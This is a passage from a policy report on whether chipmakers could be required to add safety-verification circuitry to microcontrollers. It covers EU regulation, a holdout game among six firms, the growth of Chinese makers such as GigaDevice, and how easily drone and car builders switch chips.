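One part of the act is already in force. Since September 11, 2026, companies have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72.

The technical standards are late, given how long companies need to design a chip. According to STMicroelectronics' *European Union Cyber Resilience Act*, there are 3 general standards and 35 for specific products, which were expected by the end of 2026. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, a European standards body, started the approval process for 17 of the act's standards only in August. The first European standard to support the act came out on November 18, according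 to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The standard for microcontrollers with security functions is a draft, listed as prEN 50765 in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026). Companies can rely on a standard for self-assessment only after the EU's Official Journal has listed it. Without a listed standard, every class I microcontroller would need an outside assessment.

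The companies are preparing anyway. Microchip's *An Embedded Engineers Guide to the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) tells engineers that security, once voluntary, is now a condition for entering the European market. The act is good evidence that a law can get chip companies to meet common security requirements, but much weaker evidence that they would add a circuit their customers don't want.

### Reasons to refuse

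The circuit is a minor expense for most chips, though not for the cheapest. Wrongful shutdowns could cost more. If one chip in a million wrongly stopped a machine and caused $10,000 of damage, the cost would average 1 cent per chip sold, four times the estimated quarter of a cent for a signature circuit.

The chip company would not always have to pay, because its contracts with device builders usually limit what it owes for a stopped production line. Injuries are different. If a pump or a brake hurts someone because its controller refused a valid command, the chip company can be liable along with the maker of the machine under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers defective components in products sold from December 9, 2026. A law requiring the circuit could also protect companies that built it correctly, but a company that added it voluntarily would not have that protection.

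Customers may also suspect that the circuit does more than the company admits. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A microcontroller company could not make the same denial, because its circuit would be designed to stop machines.

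#### Competition law

The six companies have 88.6% of world microcontroller revenue, so an agreement among them to stop selling chips without the circuit would draw scrutiny from competition authorities. EU guidelines generally accept a technical standard if anyone can help to write it, the process is transparent, everyone can use it on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A safety scheme would not meet the last condition, because companies would have to comply with it.

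In 2021 the European Commission found that the carmakers behind SHE (Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche) had illegally agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. An agreement to make products safer would be easier to defend, but the companies' lawyers would still prefer a law requiring the circuitry.

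#### Sales in China

Chipmakers count Chinese sales differently in their annual reports. Infineon's 29% for 2025 covers all its products in mainland China and Hong Kong. NXP counts by shipping destination, so its Chinese share for 2024, roughly a third, includes chips that later left the country inside exported goods. Texas Instruments estimated that customers with headquarters in China accounted for about a fifth of its 2024 revenue.

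The market research in the two Chinese listing applications makes it possible to compare companies by the share of their microcontroller revenue that comes from China. China accounted for about 40% of the world microcontroller market in 2024. Each company's figure is that 40% multiplied by its share of the Chinese market and divided by its share of the world market.

| Company | Share in China (%) | Share worldwide (%) | Estimated part of its microcontroller revenue from China (%) |
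|---|---|---|---|
| Microchip | 8.7 | 10.9 | 32 |
| Renesas | 13.7 | 17.5 | 32 |
| Infineon | 13.5 | 20.2 | 27 |
| NXP | 10.3 | 15.7 | 27 |
| STMicroelectronics | 8.4 | 16.9 | 20 |

These estimates are rough because the figures in the two applications conflict. Infineon's 27% is at least close to the figure in its annual report.

For Infineon, 27% is about $1.1 billion of microcontroller sales a year. A circuit that added 0.4% to the cost of every chip would cost the company about $16 million a year. Infineon would therefore worry much more about losing even a small share of its Chinese customers than about the price of the silicon. It could avoid that loss by selling those customers a version without the circuit, but the scheme would then cover fewer chips.

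### One holdout among six

A simple game shows why agreement among the companies would be fragile. Suppose six equal companies each earn a profit of 100, and adding the circuit costs each company 2. A tenth of each company's business comes from buyers who want to avoid the circuit. If any companies leave it out, these buyers move to them, and those companies share this business equally.

| Rivals that add the circuit | Profit from adding it | Profit from holding out | Gain from holding out |
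|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 | 88 | 102 | 14 |
| 2 | 88 | 105 | 17 |
| 3 | 88 | 110 | 22 |
| 4 | 88 | 120 | 32 |
| 5 | 98 | 150 | 52 |

In every row, a company earns more by leaving out the circuit, so none adds it without outside pressure. The temptation to leave it out also grows as more rivals add the circuit. If all five rivals have it, the sixth company attracts 10 from each of them and earns 150.

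If that one company held out, three-quarters of all chips sold would still have the circuit, but any buyer who wanted to avoid it could buy from that company. The scheme would fail if those buyers are the people the rule is meant to restrain.

A moderate fine would not persuade all six companies to add the circuit. With a fine of 20, three would add it and three would not. Each company that had joined would gain 17 by leaving but pay 20 in fines, while each of the others would still gain 22 by staying out. Only a fine above 52 would bring in the last company. A worldwide ban on chips without the circuit would be simpler, because a company that refused to add it would earn nothing.

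No government can impose a worldwide ban. Suppose the ban covers a region with 40% of every company's business, and the five rivals add the circuit everywhere. If the sixth company left the region, it would earn 60 elsewhere plus 30 from buyers who switched to it. That total of 90 is less than the 98 it would earn by adding the circuit everywhere too. But it could earn about 129 by selling chips with the circuit inside the region and chips without it elsewhere.

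A company could cheaply sell a second version of its chip by switching the circuit off during testing. A regional law would therefore cover only chips sold in that region unless it also governed companies' sales abroad. The EU, the United States, Japan and Switzerland could jointly pass laws covering both domestic and foreign sales by companies based in their territory. This would remove the six companies' temptation to hold out by selling chips without a working circuit, but GigaDevice and other suppliers outside those countries could still do so.

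The numbers are invented, and real buyers can't change suppliers overnight. But the result doesn't depend on many buyers being unwilling. If only 1% of business would move, the last company would still gain 7 by holding out.

### Old designs stay on sale

Microcontrollers stay on sale for a long time because device builders don't want to redesign a working product. NXP and STMicroelectronics promise to supply many of their microcontrollers for at least 10 years, and NXP promises 15 for some. Microchip's policy is to keep making a chip as long as customers order it in reasonable numbers. If the companies put the circuit only in new designs, buyers could keep ordering the old ones.

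The table shows the estimated effect on coverage if machines last 15 years, yearly sales are constant, and old designs fall steadily from all sales to none over 10 years. The last column instead assumes that a law ends sales of old designs at once.

| Years after the start | Coverage if old designs fade out over 10 years | Coverage if a law ends their sale at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 33% |
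| 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 15 | 67% | 100% |
| 20 | 92% | 100% |

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the last column. It applies to each chip a company puts on the EU market from December 11, 2027, even if the design is much older. Chips sold before then are exempt from the security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. Spare parts that replace identical components are also exempt. A safety law would probably need a similar exemption for repairs, and builders could use it to get chips without the circuit.

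Long lifetimes also make the circuit harder to design. Medam and Bruce put the working life of a vehicle at 10 to 20 years, during which encryption methods and attacks can change a great deal. But some parts of a security module can't be changed once the chip leaves the factory. A company that added a safety circuit in 2030 might still have to support the circuit's keys in 2060, after 10 years of sales and 20 years of use.

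## The rise of GigaDevice and other Chinese makers

Chinese companies are still too small to displace the six established microcontroller makers, but together they already sell every kind of chip a motor needs. A builder who wanted to avoid verification circuitry could buy a Chinese microcontroller, gate driver and set of power transistors today. The premise about buyers is therefore doubtful even if no Chinese company ever rivals Infineon. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much Chinese makers have grown. GigaDevice earned a third less from microcontrollers in 2025 than in 2022, but it sold 46% more of them.

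### GigaDevice

Zhu Yiming founded GigaDevice in Beijing in 2005. The company started with memory chips and has never owned a chip factory. In 2013 it released what it describes as China's first 32-bit microcontroller with Arm's Cortex-M3 processor core. Its GD32 line now has about 800 models. According to a company profile, GigaDevice has shipped more than 2.5 billion GD32 chips and has over 20,000 customers (GigaDevice, 2026).

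The early GD32 chips closely followed STMicroelectronics' STM32, a line that many engineers already knew. The GD32F103 has the same core and pin arrangement as the STM32F103. Most of its control registers, which a program uses to operate the timers and outputs, are at the same addresses. Many programs written for the STMicroelectronics chip therefore run on it with few changes. However, the GigaDevice chip can run at 108 megahertz instead of 72 and reads its program memory differently, which can disrupt software that depends on exact timing. Later GD32 models have more features of their own and resemble the STM32 less.

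A compatible chip only has to reproduce the parts that programs use. The signed speed limit described earlier acts on the motor's outputs without involving the motor program. If STMicroelectronics added such a circuit, GigaDevice could leave it out of its compatible chips and the same motor program would still run.

In 2019 GigaDevice also released a microcontroller based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use without a licence from Arm. This weakens the case for using Arm's core designs to spread a safety check, because a maker that disliked the check could switch to another core.

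#### Prices and sales

The table combines figures from the company's listing application and from GigaDevice's annual report for 2025.

| Year | Microcontroller revenue (million yuan) | Chips sold (million) | Average price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,825 | 344 | 8.22 |
| 2023 | 1,312 | 276 | 4.75 |
| 2024 | 1,691 | 409 | 4.13 |
| 2025 | 1,910 | 500 | 3.82 |

Microcontroller prices were unusually high in 2022 after a worldwide chip shortage, then collapsed as customers used up their stocks and demand weakened. GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue fell by 54% in 2023, mostly because of lower prices, as the number of chips it sold fell by only 20%. By 2025 it was selling 81% more chips than in 2023. This growth came at the expense of its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the chips themselves), which fell from 64.9% for microcontrollers in 2022 to 36.7% in 2024.

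Growth in microcontroller revenue has since picked up, reaching 49% in the first half of 2026, according to GigaDevice's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Prices began to rise moderately in the second quarter as wafers and packaging became more expensive. If revenue grew by 49% for the whole year, it would reach about 2.85 billion yuan, barely above the 2022 level.

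GigaDevice's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 20.3 billion yuan, 197% more than a year earlier, according to 张 (2026), *兆易创新，业绩炸裂！朱一明、葛卫东持仓未动*. Most of the increase came from memory chips, which were scarce, so these figures are little guide to demand for its microcontrollers. But its nine-month profit, excluding one-off items, was 9.4 billion yuan, about five times its microcontroller revenue for all of 2025. With that money, it could afford to sell microcontrollers at very low prices for some time, although memory profits tend to disappear when a shortage ends.

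GigaDevice, already listed in Shanghai, began trading in Hong Kong as well on January 13, 2026. The company presented the Hong Kong listing as a way to grow internationally. It had opened an international headquarters in Singapore in June 2025 and an office in Tokyo that October.

#### Motors and cars

Several of GigaDevice's recent products are for machines that a safety rule might cover. One family controls the motors in washing machines and air conditioners. Another is for motor control, floor scrubbers and humanoid robots, and a third connects the moving parts of industrial robots over a fast network. In the first half of 2026 the company also launched three gate drivers for brushless motors, so it can supply both the microcontroller and the gate driver for a machine like the power tool in the first section. A safeguard that requires the two chips to authenticate each other would not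 work if GigaDevice made both and left out the authentication.

GigaDevice's car business is much smaller. By January 2026 it had shipped more than 8 million car microcontrollers in total, according to Monika in *GigaDevice goes public in Hong Kong*, and had just announced a partnership with the carmaker Chery. By mid-year the total was above 10 million. China builds more than 30 million vehicles a year, and a modern car contains dozens of microcontrollers, so GigaDevice's chips make up a very small share of the market. Its newest car chips are for the chassis and for body functions such as doors and lights.

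#### Reliance on foreign suppliers

GigaDevice depends on outside companies for production. Its five largest suppliers accounted for 70% of its purchases in 2024, and the largest for about a quarter. It also relies heavily on imported design software. Cadence, Synopsys and an American subsidiary of Siemens together have 92% of the world market for this software, according to Bai's *GigaDevice eyes Hong Kong listing amid internal and external challenges*. In May 2025, the US government told suppliers to stop selling the software to China, but it lifted the restriction in early July.

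In theory, governments could make verification circuitry a condition for using chip design software. But the software companies would have to examine their customers' confidential designs, and the condition would not affect the hundreds of microcontrollers already in production. It would also give Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic design tools, which can handle mature chips more easily than advanced ones.

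### Other makers of microcontrollers

China Micro Semicon sells far more chips than GigaDevice, at much lower prices. Its microcontroller sales rose from 1.42 billion chips in 2023 to 3.37 billion in 2025, but the average price fell from 0.40 yuan to 0.25 yuan (about 3.5 US cents), so revenue from these chips rose by only 48%. Industrial control now accounts for 22% of its sales and cars for nearly 5%.

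The company's revenue has kept growing, reaching 1.10 billion yuan across all products in the first nine months of 2026, up 42%, according to 第一财经's *中微半导：前三季度净利润1.62亿元，同比增长6.34%* (2026). At the lower 2025 price, the quarter-cent signature circuit from the earlier estimate would add about 7% to the cost of an average chip, up from 5%.

Fortior Technology, in Shenzhen, specialises in brushless motors. Many of its controllers combine a small general-purpose processor with a second core that does the motor calculations in fixed circuitry. The second core already calculates the rotor's speed, so it would be a natural place for a speed limit. Fortior also sells gate drivers and power modules, which makes it another possible source for nearly all the chips in a motor circuit. Fortior's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of 560.9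 million yuan, up 49.6%.

Artery Technology, based in Chongqing, matters more for drones than its size suggests. One of its AT32 microcontrollers can run Betaflight, free flight-control software popular with people who build racing drones. Open-source software for small drones' motor controllers also supports chips from Artery, GigaDevice and STMicroelectronics. Armed forces in Ukraine and Russia have used large numbers of small drones built from similar parts. A rule aimed at such drones would have to cover chip makers that rank very low by revenue.

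SemiDrive, founded in 2018, is one of the more ambitious newcomers in automotive microcontrollers. It aims its E3 microcontrollers at demanding jobs such as braking, steering and battery management, where the established companies have long experience and carmakers are slowest to try a new supplier.

*全球 MCU 市場格局* (2026), from the trade magazine 電子與電腦, describes the leading companies as secure, with Chinese and other newcomers replacing them in low-end and mid-range products. The evidence from these makers fits that description. This is a problem for a safety rule that relies on the leading companies, because a cheap microcontroller is often enough to run a dangerous motor.

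### Power chips

The four Chinese companies that entered Yole Group's top 20 for power devices in 2024 came to the business from different directions.

- BYD bought a struggling chip factory in Ningbo in 2008 and developed power transistors for its electric cars.
- CRRC, the state-owned train manufacturer, gained much of its early expertise by buying control of Dynex, a British maker of power chips, in the same year. It has since moved from trains into electric cars.
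- Silan, founded in Hangzhou in 1997, sells power modules for the motors in air conditioners and other appliances, as well as chips for cars.
- CRMicro belongs to the state-owned China Resources group. It makes its own power transistors and also manufactures chips for other companies.

All four have fabs in China. Neither a foreign foundry nor a foreign chip designer could stop them from making an ordinary power transistor. Yole Group attributes their rise to domestic demand, state-led investment and cheap local wafers, and says low-cost Chinese products helped push down prices in 2024. It notes that the four are still much smaller than the leaders.

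Chinese makers could strengthen their position in cars by working directly with carmakers. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) lists BYD, CRRC, Silan and CRMicro among eight Chinese suppliers rapidly expanding in this market, partly by doing so and partly by bringing more stages of production in-house. BYD has gone furthest and also makes some of its own microcontrollers.

The growth of these companies makes the power stage an even less promising place for a safety check, because builders have more suppliers of ordinary transistors they can use instead of a locked module.

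### Chinese policy on chips for cars

The Chinese government has published standards for car chips, but apparently no quota for how many domestic chips carmakers must use. In January 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a guide that called for more than 30 car-chip standards by 2025 and more than 70 by 2030. Shared tests make it easier for carmakers to trust unfamiliar suppliers, which helps domestic makers even though the guide does not require anyone to buy from them.

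Two other published measures are more direct but limited in scope. Since January 2026, Chinese public bodies comparing bids have had to treat products made in China as if they were 20% cheaper. The preference depends on where a product is made, so a foreign company with a Chinese factory can benefit. In September 2025, China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into certain American chips, including gate drivers. In November 2025, the White House said China would end such investigations as part of the two countries' trade deal.

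Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that China's industry ministry had an informal target for carmakers to buy a fifth of their chips from Chinese suppliers by 2025. In June 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that SAIC, Changan, Great Wall and other carmakers were preparing models with only Chinese chips, the first due as early as 2026, and that officials were aiming for fully domestic supply by 2027. Different reports describe several carmakers seeking the same thing, so some official pressure is likely, but the ministry has not published a target that outsiders could check.

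The definition of a domestic chip also matters. If a target counts any chip made in China, one that STMicroelectronics designs and Hua Hong makes there might qualify, and STMicroelectronics would still decide what was on it. A target that counted only chips designed by Chinese companies would take that control away. If a target is measured by the number of chips, carmakers could also meet it largely with simple parts such as power transistors and keep foreign microcontrollers for steering and brakes.

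### How fast the Chinese makers could grow

The established companies have not yet lost much ground in revenue. By Omdia's figures, Infineon gained nearly two percentage points of the world microcontroller market in 2025, an increase of about $400 million in a year when the market barely changed in size. That increase was larger than GigaDevice's entire microcontroller revenue for the year, which was about $265 million. Infineon also led China's overall market for car chips, despite reported pressure on carmakers to buy from domestic companies.

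GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue grew by 13% that year, which raised its world share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. It now reports a 1.7% share of the market for general-purpose 32-bit microcontrollers. That market is narrower than the one in which it had 1.2% in 2024, so the two figures can't be used to measure its growth.

Demand for the established companies' chips was also strong in 2026. STMicroelectronics' third-quarter revenue across all products rose 17.9% from a year earlier, and customers wanted more than it could supply, according to EconoTimes' *STMicroelectronics Sets Q4 2026 Revenue Midpoint at $4.15 Billion* (2026). Such a shortage supports the established makers' sales but encourages their customers to try other suppliers.

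#### A projection by revenue

Suppose a company starts with GigaDevice's 1.2% of the world market. The market grows by 8.7% a year, the rate that Frost & Sullivan forecast for 2025 to 2029, and the company grows by 25% a year. Each year its share is multiplied by 1.25 ÷ 1.087, or about 1.15. After *t* years its share is:

1.2% × 1.15^*t*

To reach 10%, the share must grow by a factor of 8.33, which would take about 15 years at 15% growth a year (ln(8.33) ÷ ln(1.15)). The company would then earn roughly $7 billion a year from microcontrollers, compared with Infineon's $4 billion in 2024.

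The answer depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Company's growth per year | Basis for the rate | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | GigaDevice's microcontroller growth in 2025 | 55 |
| 25% | Assumed | 15 |
| 49% | GigaDevice's microcontroller growth in the first half of 2026 | 7 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because few companies grow that fast for seven years and the first half of 2026 was good for the whole industry. GigaDevice cites an Omdia estimate of $24.6 billion for the 2026 market, about 11% more than Omdia's total for 2025.

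A safety scheme would have to deal with all the Chinese makers, whose combined market share could reach 10% much sooner than any single maker's. If they started with 5% between them and grew by 25% a year, they would reach 10% in about five years. They might take some of that share from small suppliers elsewhere, in which case the six established companies would lose less.

#### Why the share of chips can rise faster

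GigaDevice sold 409 million microcontrollers in 2024, about 2% of the roughly 21 billion sold worldwide by the earlier estimate, so its share of units was already higher than its share of revenue. Its average price then fell by 7.5% in 2025, so a given amount of revenue represented more chips than before.

Suppose GigaDevice's revenue grew by 25% a year while its average price kept falling by 7.5% a year. The number of chips it sold would grow by about 35% a year, since 1.25 ÷ 0.925 is 1.35. If the world's average price stayed the same, the total number of chips sold worldwide would grow by 8.7% a year, as fast as total revenue. GigaDevice would then go from 2% to 10% of units in seven to eight years, half the time it would need to reach 10% of revenue. Prices have recently been rising, though, so this example is not a forecast and only shows how unit share and revenue share can diverge.

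China Micro Semicon has already grown this way. In 2025 it had about 0.5% of world microcontroller revenue. But if the world bought about 22 billion microcontrollers that year, the company made around 15% of them, up from about 9% in 2024. The world total is uncertain, so these percentages are rough.

### Whether Chinese makers would add the circuitry

Chinese makers would probably add verification circuitry to chips for foreign markets that required it. They have the skills, and GigaDevice has invested in selling abroad. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies to chip companies wherever they are based, and a law that required safety circuitry could do the same. Getting the same circuitry, under the same authority, into chips for the Chinese market would be much harder.

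#### Certificates they already have

GigaDevice has obtained several certificates that foreign customers ask for. In 2023 it had its development process certified under ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in cars. In 2024 the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified one of its software libraries under IEC 61508, a similar standard for industrial equipment. The library tests a microcontroller for faults while it runs.

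These standards concern functional safety, which means protection against failures and design errors. Meeting them doesn't show that a chip can resist a deliberate attack. One of GigaDevice's Wi-Fi microcontrollers also has a security certificate at the first level of PSA Certified, a scheme that Arm helped to create. At that level, a laboratory reviews the company's answers to a questionnaire but does not attack the chip.

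GigaDevice says its newest car microcontrollers have a security module that follows the full EVITA design, the largest of three from a European research project. Nations Technologies, a microcontroller maker in Shenzhen, sells Trusted Platform Modules that meet the international standard for PCs. Chinese companies have already built two of the security technologies that spread through the established makers' markets, and their engineers could probably build a safety circuit too.

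#### China's cryptography rules

China has its own cryptographic methods, and a safety circuit sold there would probably have to support them. SM2 creates and checks signatures, SM3 computes hashes and SM4 encrypts data. All three are also in international ISO standards. An SM2 signature takes 64 bytes and requires about the same kind of calculation as ECDSA, a conventional scheme that can already run on a small microcontroller.

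The Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, requires testing or certification for listed products that affect national security or the public interest, but it doesn't require every commercial product to use these methods. Operators of critical infrastructure must use approved cryptography where other rules call for it, so a power station or railway might be unable to use a motor controller that accepted only foreign signatures.

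Supporting both sets of methods would be a minor problem on a large car microcontroller and a serious one on a very cheap chip. The difference may widen as companies replace conventional signatures with ones that resist quantum computers. The United States had already chosen Dilithium and other schemes when a Chinese standards institute began collecting proposals for new national methods in 2025. A chip designed now for a 20-year life might need room for two new signature schemes whose sizes are not yet known.

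#### Whose signature counts

Chinese law already requires manufacturers to build some controls into their products, and the government has no general objection to machines that block their owners' commands. A mandatory national standard for small civilian drones, in force since June 2024, requires an electronic fence that keeps them out of restricted areas. Another, in force since May 2026, is meant to prevent a new drone from flying until its owner has registered and activated it. New types of car have also had to meet a national cybersecurity standard since January 2026.

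GigaDevice and other Chinese makers operate under Chinese authority. When Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged remote shutdown functions, they were concerned that a foreign company or government might control chips in China. They would have the same concern about a microcontroller that ran only programs with an American or European signature, and Western governments would be equally unwilling to let a Chinese authority approve the programs in their factories.

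Makers could solve the commercial part of this problem by building one circuit and loading a different public key for each region, so that chips in Europe follow European rules and chips in China follow Chinese ones. The circuit would be widespread, but there would be no common safety rule, since each government could approve programs or limits that the others considered dangerous.

A chip could instead hold both keys. If a signature from either authority were enough, a builder could go to the more permissive one. If the chip required both, each government could stop machines in the other's territory by withholding its signature. Without a treaty, the two governments would probably accept neither version, except perhaps for a few fixed limits that both could sign once and leave unchanged.

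Exports would not guarantee that the cheapest chips include the circuitry either. China Micro Semicon's main customers are in China, although many of the finished products may go abroad. A foreign law could make the companies that export those products choose chips with the circuitry, but it would not affect products that stayed in China, and China Micro Semicon could keep making the cheaper version for them.

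## How easily buyers could switch to chips without the circuitry

Chinese makers weaken a safety rule only if device builders can use their chips. A drone builder can already buy a flight-control board with a Chinese microcontroller and load free software that supports it. Switching to a Chinese microcontroller in a car's brakes probably takes a year or so of redesign and testing. Builders whose machines the rule forbids have the strongest reason to switch, and switching is easy for small, simple machines.

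### What a new microcontroller costs the builder

Replacing one microcontroller with another can involve five kinds of cost, which differ greatly between products.

| Cost | Small drone's flight controller | Car's braking or steering unit |
|---|---|---|
| Board layout | Almost nothing if the chips are pin-compatible | New board and new electrical tests |
| Software | Free once open-source software supports the chip | The unit's maker adapts its own code and repeats its tests |
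| Development tools | Mostly the same for chips with Arm cores | Possibly new licences for tools approved for safety work |
| Safety certification | Usually none for hobby drones | Stress tests for the chip and a new safety analysis for the unit |
| Supply guarantee | Builder buys whatever is in stock | Builder needs the same chip for ten years or more |

The circuit board is often the easiest part of switching to another chip. PCBWay's *Acci FPV Flight Controller* describes an open design for small drones that its creator tested with both STMicroelectronics' STM32F405 and Artery's AT32F435, which fit the same board. When no pin-compatible chip exists, losing one part can force a builder to redesign the whole board, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design. The magazine recommends putting the microcontroller on a small separate module so that only the module has to change.

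Adapting the software usually costs more. A program that works the timers and outputs of one chip may not run on another, even if both have the same processor core. Users of ArduPilot, free software for drones and other unmanned vehicles, discussed this in the forum thread *Plans to support alternates to STM hardware?* One user pointed out that Artery's chips work with common development tools such as Keil and IAR, but ArduPilot runs on a small operating system called ChibiOS, which did not support them. Somebody would have had to adapt ChibiOS first, and a later reply said there were no plans to do so. A company that builds survey drones around ArduPilot is therefore more dependent on STMicroelectronics than a hobbyist with simpler software.

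### Drones during the chip shortage

A flight controller reads a drone's motion sensors and tells the motors how fast to turn. In most small drones, separate motor controllers with their own microcontrollers carry out those commands. Before the chip shortage that began in 2020, nearly all these boards used STM32 chips. Draft guidelines for board makers from the developers of the flight software Betaflight covered four families of microcontroller, all from STMicroelectronics (Betaflight, 2022).

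The shortage made those chips expensive and hard to find. According to the drone hobbyist Vitroid (2024), in *AT32*, an STM32F405 cost $10 to $15 at one point, while an AT32F435 cost $2 to $3. Makers of motor controllers switched first. Their software is simpler, and customers rarely know or care which microcontroller is inside.

Flight controllers took longer. Betaflight's developers were adding code for the AT32F435 in January 2023, and some manufacturers rushed out boards with an unofficial copy of the software. By February 2024 at least ten manufacturers were using the chip. Version 4.5, which fully supports it, came out that April, according to *Betaflight Firmware 4.5.0* (WaF Bot, 2024). Official support therefore took about 15 months from the early code to the finished release, although boards were on sale well before then.

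A chip that closely resembles the STM32 on paper may still work badly in flight. Vitroid recalls in *AT32 FCs are coming* that GigaDevice's chips caused trouble in motor controllers before Artery's arrived. A flight controller for model aircraft that used a GigaDevice chip also did badly. In the forum thread *All flight controllers are out of stock or overpriced*, one user complained that a once-reliable board now had bad copies with different chips.

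Vitroid says the developers spent "hundreds of hours" on the Chinese AT32 chips. If a company had paid for 500 hours at $60 an hour, the work would have cost $30,000. At shortage prices the AT32 saved roughly $10 a board, so the company would have recovered that cost after 3,000 boards. At the prices of early 2024, when the STM32F405 had fallen to $4 or $5, it would have needed about 15,000. But volunteers did much of the work and gave the result away, so the next builder to use the chip paid almost nothing for the software.

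This matters more for a safety rule than the original effort does, because a builder who dislikes the circuitry wouldn't have to repeat the 500 hours.

The shortage also made later switches easier. INAV, related software for drones and model aircraft, lists five microcontrollers or groups of them in its *Hardware Design Guidelines*, and only the AT32F435 is not from STMicroelectronics. Betaflight has gone further by adding initial support for the APM32F40X, a Chinese series, and for a chip from the British company Raspberry Pi in its December 2025 version (*Release Notes*). The developers also moved the code for each type of microcontroller into its own folder, so they have less to rewrite when they add another. The contributor jianpingwu1 (2025) submitted settings for boards that use either of two GigaDevice chips, and added settings for a third chip in *Add GD32H757VSTART FC board config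 file support* (2026).

A drone part from China may contain a European chip. Nearly 97% of Ukrainian drone producers named China as a primary source of imports, according to a report summarised by the Washington think tank FDD (2025). FDD says the producers rely on cheap Chinese flight controllers. Many of these boards use STM32 chips, which are made by the European company STMicroelectronics. If STMicroelectronics added verification circuitry to its chips, the circuitry would reach some of these drones, at least until the Chinese board makers changed chips.

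### Cars during the chip shortage

The maker of a braking or steering unit has its own code, often developed over many years, so it can't download finished software for a new microcontroller. It also has to show that the brakes or steering still work when part of the chip fails.

Carmakers first require the chip itself to have AEC-Q100 qualification, which means it has survived a specified set of stress tests. According to SiliconExpert's *How Semiconductors Brought the Automotive Industry to its Knees* (2023), car chips typically go through a different and longer test process than ordinary commercial ones. A brake maker therefore can't relieve a shortage by buying the ordinary version of the same chip.

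The brake unit must then meet the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, usually at its strictest level, ASIL D. GigaDevice says it is certified at that level, which removes one obstacle for a customer. The brake maker still has to work out how the new chip can fail, write software that detects those failures and test the complete unit.

SupplyICs' *Semiconductor Second Source Qualification Timeline and MCU Reliability 2026* estimates that switching to another chip takes 9 to 18 months for cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. Finding and sampling the chip takes one or two months and redesigning the board takes two to four, which leaves roughly six to twelve for software and testing. SupplyICs is a parts broker, so this is a trade estimate rather than a measured average, and a steering unit could well take longer.

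Carmakers' behavior during the shortage fits an estimate of that size. They drastically cut production in 2021, according to a magazine column that BINUS University reposted as *The Automotive Industry and the Chip Shortage*. McKinsey's *Semiconductor shortage* found no short-term solution, since making a chip took at least four months on average. McKinsey expected carmakers and their main suppliers to order enough chips in 2022 for about 120 million cars, although carmakers were likely to sell only about 83 million. Ordering about 45% more chips than they needed looked safer to them than relying on a quick switch to a different chip.

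Some companies did switch microcontrollers. The software company Siemens describes developers who had to redesign control units around different ones. Tesla told shareholders in 2021 that it had coped with the chip shortage partly by moving quickly to new microcontrollers and writing software for chips from new suppliers. Tesla writes much more of its own software than most carmakers, which buy many control units complete with code. Bain's *How Your Engineering Team Can Help Solve the Chip Shortage* recommends testing several acceptable parts in advance, which lets a company switch much faster.

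The shortage is an imperfect guide to how carmakers would respond to a safety rule. Other makers' chips were scarce too, which made switching harder than it would normally be. Carmakers also expected the shortage to end, so waiting often made more sense than a redesign that would be finished after the old chip was back in stock. A safety rule would be permanent, and a carmaker that objected to the circuitry could choose another chip for its next model, when it has to design and test new control units anyway. The switching cost therefore protects the established companies for only one generation of a product.

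Carmakers have little reason to object to the circuitry, because their brake software would pass its check and they already accept security modules. A safety rule would be most secure in cars, where few buyers want to avoid it.

Pumps, appliances and factory machines fall somewhere between drones and cars in how easily their makers could switch chips. Shared software is making the switch easier. The open-source operating system Zephyr supports 14 development boards from GigaDevice, according to the Zephyr Project's *GigaDevice Semiconductor*. A program written for Zephyr still needs some adjustment when the chip changes, but much less than one written for a single maker's registers.

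### Average coverage over time

A simple formula combines the companies that comply, the buyers who leave them and the slow replacement of old machines. Let *s* be the share of new machines that would use the complying companies' chips if nobody switched, *d* the fraction of those companies' buyers who leave because of the circuitry, and *r* the fraction of all machines that owners replace each year. After *t* years, coverage is:

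*s*(1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*)

The first two factors together give the share of new machines with the circuitry, and the last gives the share of machines in use that are new enough to have it. The formula assumes that the number of machines stays the same, that old and new machines are equally likely to need replacing, and that every complying company starts at once.

Suppose the complying companies supply 75% of new machines, 10% of their buyers switch to companies that don't comply, and owners replace 8% of machines a year. After ten years, about 43% of machines (0.92^10) would still date from before the rule. Of the other 57%, 67.5% (0.75 × 0.9) would have the circuitry, so about 38% of all machines would have it.

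The 75% is close to an earlier estimate of the six companies' share of chips by number, which assumed that other makers charge half the average price. If the others charge a quarter of the average, the six supply about 54%, and coverage after ten years would be only 27%. Uncertainty about how many chips each company sells affects coverage more than a plausible error in *d*. Even if no buyers left, coverage in the original example would rise only from 38% to 42%.

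The outcome would differ for cars and small drones. The table's assumptions about them are also invented: complying companies start with 90% of the car market and 50% of the drone market, 1% of car buyers and 40% of drone buyers leave those companies, and owners replace 6% of cars and 30% of drones a year.

| Years after the start | General example | Cars | Small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 24% | 25% |
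| 10 | 38% | 41% | 29% |
| 20 | 55% | 63% | 30% |
| Upper limit | 68% | 89% | 30% |

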